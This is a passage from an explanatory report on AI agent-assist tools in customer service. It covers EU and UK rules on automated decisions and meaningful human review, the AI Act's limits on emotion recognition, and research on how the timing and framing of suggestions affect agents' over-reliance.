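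The customer must also show that the effect on her is serious. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and a payment plan for electricity debt is fairly close to credit. The most detailed official guide to other cases comes from the UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with almost the same wording on effects. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells companies to consider the effect on a person's finances, housing, health, job and access to essential services. Freezing a bank account can be serious enough.

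Most refunds would probably not qualify. Being refused 15 euros for a cold meal hardly changes a customer's circumstances, but a refund of 900 euros may decide whether they can pay the rent. The ICO recognises that the same kind of decision can be serious for some people and not for others. In its view, a company that can't reliably tell the two groups apart should apply the safeguards to everybody.

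The reason for the refusal also matters. If a manager has set a 30-day limit for returns and the software only checks the date, the ICO would probably regard the manager as having made the decision in advance. The ICO gives the example of a shop that decides which payment cards to accept. But if the software advises against a refund because a customer's past returns look like fraud, it is making a judgement about her.

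Many agent-assist suggestions, such as a drafted apology or a link to a help article, fall outside these rules because they decide nothing about the customer. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) similarly gives an AI summary of a meeting as an example of something unlikely to have a serious effect.

### What regulators expect the human to do

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 already required more than "a token review", as Rijo recounts. The ICO's draft spells out what that means. The person must:

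- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand how the system works, what its limits are and what risks it carries;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The company must meet these criteria for every decision. Checking a sample is not enough, because no one has reviewed the other decisions. The review must also come before the company applies the decision to the customer. An agent who reconsiders a refusal after a complaint may correct it, but she was not involved in making it.

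In an example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee's frequent late arrivals, and a human resources manager reviews the records before deciding whether to issue a warning. In the electricity example, the agent would have to look at the customer's payments and circumstances, and she would need the authority to grant the plan against the system's advice. An agent who has to ask a supervisor before every exception has little authority, though the supervisor's review might count as a human decision if it is thorough.

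The ICO's list of criteria does not mention time, but how well an agent can review a request depends on how long she has. If she handles 60 payment plan requests in a shift and reviewing each one properly takes four minutes, the reviews alone take four hours. A target that allows 30 seconds per request would make the review a formality, however well trained she is.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, describes court precedents as scarce and therefore also draws on research and the experience of the authority's staff. The final version of July 2025 requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An agent can add most by considering those unused factors,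 for example if the customer has just told her about a new job that is not in the records.

The largest penalty so far concerns decisions in which the regulator found no human involvement. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros for automatically blocking drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber disputes the findings, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*. The case does not settle how much review is enough when an employee does approve the decision. But it shows that Article 22 protects workers as well as customers, so an employer whose software suspended service agents over low ratings could face the same charge.

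### The UK now allows more automation

The UK changed its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, companies may let software alone make serious decisions if they provide safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health information. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system. Companies must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and have a human step in.

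The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and the safeguards apply only to such decisions. If the electricity company can claim that its agent decided, the customer loses those safeguards. An agent who merely confirms the software's answer can therefore leave the customer worse off than openly automated software would, because the customer gets neither a real human judgement nor the right to demand one.

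The ICO's guidance may still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the regulator planned to publish a final version in summer 2026, and a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

### The AI Act protects agents more than their judgement

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves and places the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. A separate article requires employers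 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not cover most suggestions to agents. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, does not include drafting replies or searching a knowledge base in general customer service. It does include AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, or that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. AI that grades each agent's calls for her manager is therefore high-risk. Many products combine this grading with reply drafting, which is normally not high-risk on its own, so a company could make its system high-risk by switching on the grading.

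The AI Act exempts some systems on the list that do only minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. The GDPR's definition of profiling, which the Act adopts, includes analysing someone's performance at work. A supplier would therefore struggle to argue that its grades for agents are only a minor aid to the manager.

In a typical contact centre, Article 14 would thus require safeguards against managers trusting AI-generated grades of their agents too much, but not against agents trusting AI-drafted refund replies too much. Safeguards would also be required if the suggestion served another use on the high-risk list, such as evaluating a private customer's creditworthiness. An AI suggestion to bank staff about who should get a payment plan may well be high-risk for that reason.

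None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but British law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The duties for uses in Annex III, including employment, now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These may make some of the boundaries clearer. The GDPR's rules apply in the meantime.

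### Prompts to sound warmer or slow down

The AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, and the amending law did not postpone it. It has an exception for medical or safety reasons, but none for workers who consent. It covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour such as voice, face or typing style. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) quotes an example of illegal use from the Commission's guidelines, in which a call centre uses webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions, such as anger.

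The ban does not cover tracking customers' emotions, and the guidelines give a call centre that does this by voice as an example, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. Software that infers emotions from written text is also outside the ban. Analysing customers' emotions by voice still counts as high-risk under Annex III, and the company has to tell callers about it.

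A phone call contains both the agent's and the customer's voices, so the legality of a prompt depends on whose voice the software analyses and what it infers. Under the Act's preamble, detecting an obvious feature such as a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The table applies these rules to prompts that an agent might see.

| What the software analyses | Prompt | Does the ban apply? |
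|---|---|---|
| The customer's voice | "The caller sounds angry. Slow down." | No |
| The agent's speaking speed | "You are speaking very fast." | Probably not |
| The wording of the agent's chat message | "Add an apology." | No |
| The agent's tone of voice | "Try to sound warmer." | Unclear |
| The agent's voice, to detect irritation | "You sound irritated." | Yes, unless an exception applies |

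The prompt to sound warmer is the hardest case. A supplier could argue that warmth is a way of speaking and that the software doesn't infer what the agent feels. But if developers trained it on recordings that people had labelled as friendly or annoyed, it does much the same thing as a system that detects emotions. A regulator would probably look at how the software works as well as the wording of the prompt.

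The guidelines also allow call centres to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if they do not share the data with human resources staff, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. A private exercise with recorded calls would fit this exception well. A live prompt during a real call is harder to describe as training, and the exception would no longer apply if the emotion score behind it appeared in the agent's performance review. The guidelines are not binding, so the final interpretation of the law would rest with the CJEU.

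This affects the St. Gallen researchers' idea of turning on prompts when a voice signal shows pressure. An EU employer could use the caller's voice for this. Using the agent's voice to detect stress would be risky, because the employer would have to argue either that stress is not an emotion or that the tool serves a medical or safety purpose, and improving service is not such a purpose.

### A right to override that nobody uses

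A formal power to intervene is weak evidence that a human decided, because agents who can override the software may never do so. The caseworkers in Los Angeles often followed wrong advice that they were free to reject, and Taobao's agents often left dissatisfied customers to the AI.

The SCHUFA judgment partly answers this objection, because the court considered what banks did with a low score, not what they were free to do. The ICO likewise expects the reviewer to actually affect the outcome. Article 14 of the AI Act is weaker here, because it requires that overseers be able to notice automation bias and override the system, but someone who knows about the bias may still be unable to tell which suggestion is wrong.

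Judging by practice is difficult because how often agents follow advice does not show whether they checked it. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a recommendation that agents follow 98 times in 100 could play a determining role even if they checked it every time. None of these rules sets a minimum override rate, and a quota would be a bad solution because agents with a very accurate system would have to reject correct recommendations to meet it.

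The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that companies implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator wants them to record how the human took part. A log of the documents the agent opened, with her reason for the decision in her own words, would be better evidence than a click on "confirm", although agents under time pressure can learn to fill in reasons just as routinely.

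A customer knows only that a person refused her request, because the evidence of how that person decided is in the company's files. But under the GDPR, the company must be able to show that it follows the regulation's rules, so if it claims that an agent made the decision, it needs records to support that claim.

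## When a suggestion appears and who has the last word

An agent's control over a decision depends partly on what the software does before she acts. If it has already filled in a form and chosen a solution, she can agree with one click but has to work to disagree. If it waits for her question, she has at least started to think about the case, but she may never ask. Three companies have made this choice differently, and experiments in other kinds of work give some idea of each design's drawbacks.

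### What three companies sell

CallMiner, which sells software for analysing customer conversations, lets agents ask for guidance during a contact. According to destinationCRM's *CallMiner Adds AI to Real-Time Agent Performance and Customer Experience*, a trade-press report of the company's announcement, the answer comes from the employer's knowledge base and links to its source. Separate alerts appear unprompted to remind agents of required steps. The software also notifies supervisors each time an agent asks for guidance.

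IBM's agent assist does much more before the agent acts. When a bank customer says they don't recognise a charge, the software retrieves their recent transactions, fills in the dispute form and recommends a solution before the agent has asked a follow-up question. For a customer who can't make this month's payment, it shows their payment history and the bank's pre-approved hardship options. Agents then "review and confirm".

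Cisco's Webex assistant notifies agents without being asked, but they have to click the notification to see the suggestion. If they miss it, they can still ask for a suggestion later. Suggestions stay on the screen until the contact ends, and Cisco tells agents in its guide to verify each one before using it.

| | CallMiner | IBM | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a suggestion | The agent's question | The customer's words | A notification, then the agent's click |
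| What the agent gets | An answer from the knowledge base | A filled-in form and a recommended solution | Something to say or a next step |
| How she can check it | Link to the source | Review before confirming | Source button |

None of the three documents contains data to support the benefits it claims. IBM claims shorter calls and more problems solved at the first contact, and promises to make every agent perform like the best one. Cisco similarly promises that agents will match their most experienced colleagues. At Taobao, however, the lowest-rated agents improved with suggestions but remained the lowest-rated group.

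IBM's example of the disputed charge also shows a risk of preparing too much. The charge may be fraud, but the customer may have forgotten a subscription, or their partner may have used the card. At the business-software company, strong agents often asked more questions before they diagnosed a problem. An agent who is given a completed dispute form may skip those questions. A bank could test this by giving the form to a random half of its agents and comparing how many disputes customers later withdraw between the two groups.

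### When a suggestion is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) explains when software should act without being asked. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or create an appointment. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want this help and acted only if the expected benefit was greater than that of doing nothing.

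The same rule works for a service desk. In an invented example, a right suggestion saves the agent 20 seconds, a wrong one costs her 40, and reading either takes 5. If p is the probability that the suggestion is right, the software should show it only when:

20 × p − 40 × (1 − p) − 5 > 0, which means p > 75%

On a hard call, the agent would have to search for longer, so a right suggestion saves 35 seconds. But reading it while listening to an upset caller now costs the equivalent of 12:

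35 × p − 40 × (1 − p) − 12 > 0, which means p > 69%

The threshold falls because the extra saving outweighs the extra effort of reading. If reading a suggestion delayed the agent by more than about 16 seconds, the threshold would rise above 75%, and the software should then show fewer suggestions on hard calls than on easy ones. Horvitz described how deep concentration on another task raises the threshold and being in a hurry lowers it. An agent with an angry caller is both concentrating and in a hurry, so a company can't tell from the rule alone whether to show her more or fewer suggestions. The company would have to measure how much reading them delays her.

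The threshold also depends on whether the company counts repeat contacts. The 40 seconds for a wrong suggestion cover only the agent's delay. If the mistake brings the customer back for another eight-minute chat, the loss is 480 seconds, and the threshold on an ordinary call rises from 75% to 97%. Even the filtered answers at Capital One, which were right 95% of the time, would fall short of that. The true threshold would be lower than 97%, because agents catch some mistakes and some customers never come back, but a company that considers only handling time will still set it too low.

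Horvitz uses the probability that the user wants help, but the probability that the help is correct also matters to an agent. Suppose suggestions are right 90% of the time. When an agent needs help, a right suggestion saves her 20 seconds and a wrong one loses her 40, so she saves 14 seconds on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40). When she already knows the answer, she saves nothing. She spends 5 seconds reading the suggestion either way. A new agent who needs help in 80% of cases gains about 6 seconds per suggestion, while a veteran who needs it in 20% loses about 2. The same suggestion should therefore appear for the new agent but not for the veteran.

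The software can also ask before showing a suggestion. LookOut did this when it was moderately confident, and if the user didn't respond, it apologised and disappeared. In the invented example, a small cue might take 1 second to notice and another 2 to open. To save the most time, the software should then show nothing if the agent needs help in fewer than 14% of cases, the cue between 14% and 57%, and the full suggestion above that. Cisco's notification is such a cue, and agents in the St. Gallen field study asked for something similar.

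Two other features of LookOut would suit a service desk. The program waited longer before offering help with long emails, because users spent more time on them before they wanted any. When it could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week instead of guessing an hour. An agent-assist system that cannot determine a refund date could likewise show the relevant passage of the rules and leave the date to the agent.

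### Programmers accept help at a break in the work

Programmers may have more attention to spare just after finishing something than in the middle of a task. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five working days. The developers used a tool from the software company JetBrains that offered unprompted suggestions for improving their code.

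| When the tool offered help | Offers | Share that developers opened |
|---|---|---|
| After they had saved a finished piece of work (a "commit") | 155 | 52% |
| After they had given the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% |
| After they had rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one developer compared the offers to advertising. This suggests that a customer service agent who has just deleted a draft probably doesn't want another one straight away.

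The tool reviewed the code after a commit, but after a rejected edit it explained the edit or proposed an alternative. The figures therefore don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the kind of help offered. A developer could also open an offer without finding it useful. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

Kuo and colleagues report that developers took 45 seconds on average to respond to a suggestion when the tool started the conversation, and 101 seconds when they started it themselves. They see this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. But they timed only suggestions that developers accepted or copied, and developers may have asked about harder problems than the tool raised by itself. A quick acceptance can also mean that the developer checked the suggestion less.

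A customer needs information such as a refund date during the chat, whereas a programmer can wait for a review until the work is finished. Holding suggestions until a break therefore suits notes, follow-up tasks and training better than answering the customer. During a chat, an agent-assist system can at best use short pauses, such as when the customer looks for an order number.

Another approach is to judge from people's behaviour whether they are busy. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds suggestions while a programmer is typing quickly, correcting a lot or making many errors. In customer service, using the same signals could withhold help from those who need it most, since an agent who keeps rewriting her reply may not know the answer.

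*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compares three versions of a programming tool: one that waits for requests, one that offers help unprompted, and one that offers help unprompted and also appears on the screen as a collaborator. The field studies of customer service agents only compared working with a tool to working without one, so they can't show whether the same suggestions would have worked better on request.

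### Asking for the agent's own answer first

An agent who has to decide before she sees the suggestion can't simply accept it. Psychologists call design features that make people think for themselves, such as this one or a delay before the advice appears, "cognitive forcing functions". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such features reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people tended to trust and like a design less when it improved their decisions. The features also helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort, more than they helped others.

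Such features can also make people reject more correct advice, according to earlier research reviewed in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024). People may want to defend an answer they have committed to. In an experiment in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), laypeople judged photographs for skin cancer before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Whether they followed the AI depended partly on their first answer, and they tended to prefer a false alarm to a missed cancer. An agent may have a similar bias, for example towards refusing refunds if managers criticise her only for granting refunds she should have refused.

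The time this takes is easier to estimate. Suppose a team handles 1,000 chats a day and an agent needs 20 seconds to settle on her own answer first. Doing this in every chat would take more than five and a half hours a day and cancel out the 20 seconds that a correct suggestion saves. If the company requires it only in the 50 chats that involve a large refund, it takes about 17 minutes a day. Deciding first therefore makes sense for a few decisions with serious consequences, but not for ordinary replies.

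### When people have to ask for advice

When advice appears only on request, agents can choose when to look at it, but many people rarely ask. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 142 people choose between exercise programmes for fictitious clients. For some questions, participants could click to see an AI's advice. The half with the lower need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) opened it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the other half.

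The AI was right on 75% of the questions. If people opened the advice regardless of its quality, the first group would see about 16 of every 75 correct suggestions and 5 of every 25 wrong ones. They would avoid most of the bad advice only because they rarely opened any, so they would miss most of the good advice too. Caseworkers in Los Angeles also rarely asked their chatbot for help.

Advice given only on request also can't correct an agent who is wrongly sure of her answer. CallMiner's approach is sensible here, because it shows alerts about required steps unprompted and gives other guidance only when the agent asks.

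Buçinca and colleagues then used a program to choose whether each question came with the AI's advice and a reason, the reason alone, a button for requesting both, or nothing. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants made better decisions with this program than when they always saw the advice. In the larger experiment, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

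However, the researchers had identified the AI's wrong answers for the program, which often hid them. A company doesn't have this information; if it did, it would correct the answers. The experiments show how much a perfect filter could achieve, but a real confidence filter also hides many right answers.

The larger experiment also tested showing the AI's reason without its recommendation. People with a low need for cognition learned more this way than when they saw both, but they also followed the AI's wrong advice more often. That trade-off might be worthwhile in a training exercise, where a mistake harms nobody, but not with a real customer.

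### Second opinions and an AI that argues back

A careful agent might ask a colleague whether the AI is right. Lu and colleagues tested second opinions with 428 people who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer for all 20 reviews and was right on 15. Some participants also saw another person's answers. They followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions but also fewer of its right ones, so their accuracy did not change significantly. These participants also took longer if the other person often disagreed with the AI.

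The published statistical model shows why second opinions failed to help. Without one, a typical participant followed the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When the second opinion came from someone who usually agreed with the AI but disagreed on that review, these shares fell to 67% and 55%. Over 100 such reviews, 75 of which the AI had classified correctly, the participant would lose 15 right answers and gain only 6, because disagreement made people doubt the AI without helping them see when it was wrong, and the AI was usually right.

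In a second experiment with 516 people, it made no clear difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI. A company therefore can't expect better results just by adding a second model that comments on the first.

Some of the second opinions were inaccurate by design. The people who disagreed most with the AI agreed with it on only 30% of the reviews, so they could have been right on at most 55%. An experienced colleague would be a better adviser. The participants also took a median of only 176 seconds for the whole first experiment, or less than nine seconds for each review of almost 300 words. Most of them can't have read the reviews properly, so they had little basis for deciding which adviser was right. An agent who has followed the whole conversation with a customer has more information to base that decision on.

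In a third experiment, 336 people either never saw a second opinion or could request one. The overall pattern was much the same, although having the option no longer added time. People who requested at least one opinion and whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI did best. They followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often. But these people chose to ask and may have been more careful than the others to begin with.

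An AI can also question the user's answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, asked 140 people to sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task people could do alone with about 80% accuracy. Everyone decided first and then got help from one of three AIs. The first recommended a category, the second listed evidence for and against each category, and the third always argued against the participant's choice, even when it agreed with that choice.

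People did best with the plain recommendation when the AI was 90% accurate. When it was 65% accurate, they tended to do best with the evidence, but the advantage over the recommendation could be due to chance. The AI that argued back reduced over-reliance in some comparisons, but it also made people reject more correct advice, and people were reluctant to keep using it.

Each version had just over 20 participants, and the better AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so the results on over-reliance are imprecise. They still suggest that a company should consider how good its tool is before deciding how it should present suggestions. On topics where the tool is often wrong, it could show the agent the rules for and against a refund without giving a verdict. Arguing against every reply would exhaust agents and, with a good tool, mostly steer them away from right answers.

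### Sources and uncertainty signals

A source link lets the agent check the suggestion against something the AI did not write, unlike an explanation, which comes from the same system and can be just as wrong. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier experiments that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without AI explanations. None of the experiments on these remedies tested source links, so the case for them rests on the effort a check takes and the errors it prevents.

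For the ordinary call in the invented example, suppose that suggestions are right 90% of the time and that opening the source takes 10 seconds and reveals every mistake. The table shows the average time saved or lost per suggestion.

| | Counting only this contact | Counting an eight-minute repeat chat for each missed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the suggestion unchecked | Saves 9 seconds | Loses 35 seconds |
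| Agent checks the source first | Saves 3 seconds | Saves 3 seconds |

An agent whose manager looks only at handling time has a good reason not to open a suggestion's source, even though the company is better off if she checks it. Linking to the exact sentence instead of a ten-page article would reduce this conflict because checking would take less time.

Agents could skip some of these checks if they knew which suggestions were doubtful. Cao and colleagues tested four ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty in the skin cancer experiment. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its raw confidence as a percentage. A third group saw a calibrated percentage, so answers scored 90% are right about nine times in ten. The fourth group saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, given as a number of similar cases.

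Calibrated percentages had no significant benefit over raw ones. Frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI and made them less inclined to stick to their first answer. An agent might see the message "Of 10 similar refund questions, the system answered 7 correctly." The company can only write this if experts have checked enough similar answers, and it can't base the figure on a relevance score like Google Cloud's.

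Showing an accuracy figure can also lead people to rely too much on a weak tool. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied more on an AI whenever they saw a figure for its accuracy, even if the figure was 50% on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing.

### Targets, monitoring and the freedom to ignore

Managers can undo a careful design by rewarding agents for using more suggestions. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and the company wants agents to use 90% of its suggestions. Even an agent who recognises every mistake would have to send at least 10 wrong suggestions out of every 100 she receives to meet this target. A 70% target would not force her to send any wrong suggestions, but it would still reward her equally for sending right and wrong ones.

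A tool can help without a high adherence target, as it did at the business-software company, where agents turned down most suggestions. A target would also make the adherence figures less informative. Agents may use few suggestions on a topic because the tool is weak there, and managers would miss this if agents clicked on suggestions just to meet the target.

For a better measure, a supervisor could read 50 suggestions that agents used and 50 that they rejected, and check which were right. At two minutes each, this would take a little over three hours. It would show whether agents mostly send wrong drafts or mostly reject good ones. More training on the rules might help agents who send wrong drafts, while those who reject good ones may need evidence that the tool is reliable on a particular topic.

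Monitoring can discourage agents from asking for help. CallMiner's flags show supervisors where agents need support, and destinationCRM reports that companies can use them to find gaps in the knowledge base, compare performance and plan coaching. But an agent who asks 30 questions a week would appear in the supervisor's reports as someone who needs help, while one who guesses would not appear at all. If agents expect this to count against them, they will ask less, and the company will lose the information it wanted. The company could avoid much of the problem by grouping questions by topic and leaving out names, unless an agent asks for coaching.

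If an agent must enter a reason for rejecting a suggestion but not for accepting one, accepting is less work. She may also expect more blame for her own mistake than for one she copied from the company's software. The company could instead ask for a reason in a random sample of cases, whether the agent accepted or rejected the suggestion.

Agents also need time to disagree. Suppose an agent rejects 20 drafts in a shift and needs an extra minute each time to find the right answer herself. She finishes 20 minutes behind a colleague who sends every draft unread. If both have the same target for handling time, she is free to reject drafts only as long as she can risk missing it. The company could leave those minutes out of her handling time when a later check shows she was right to reject the draft.
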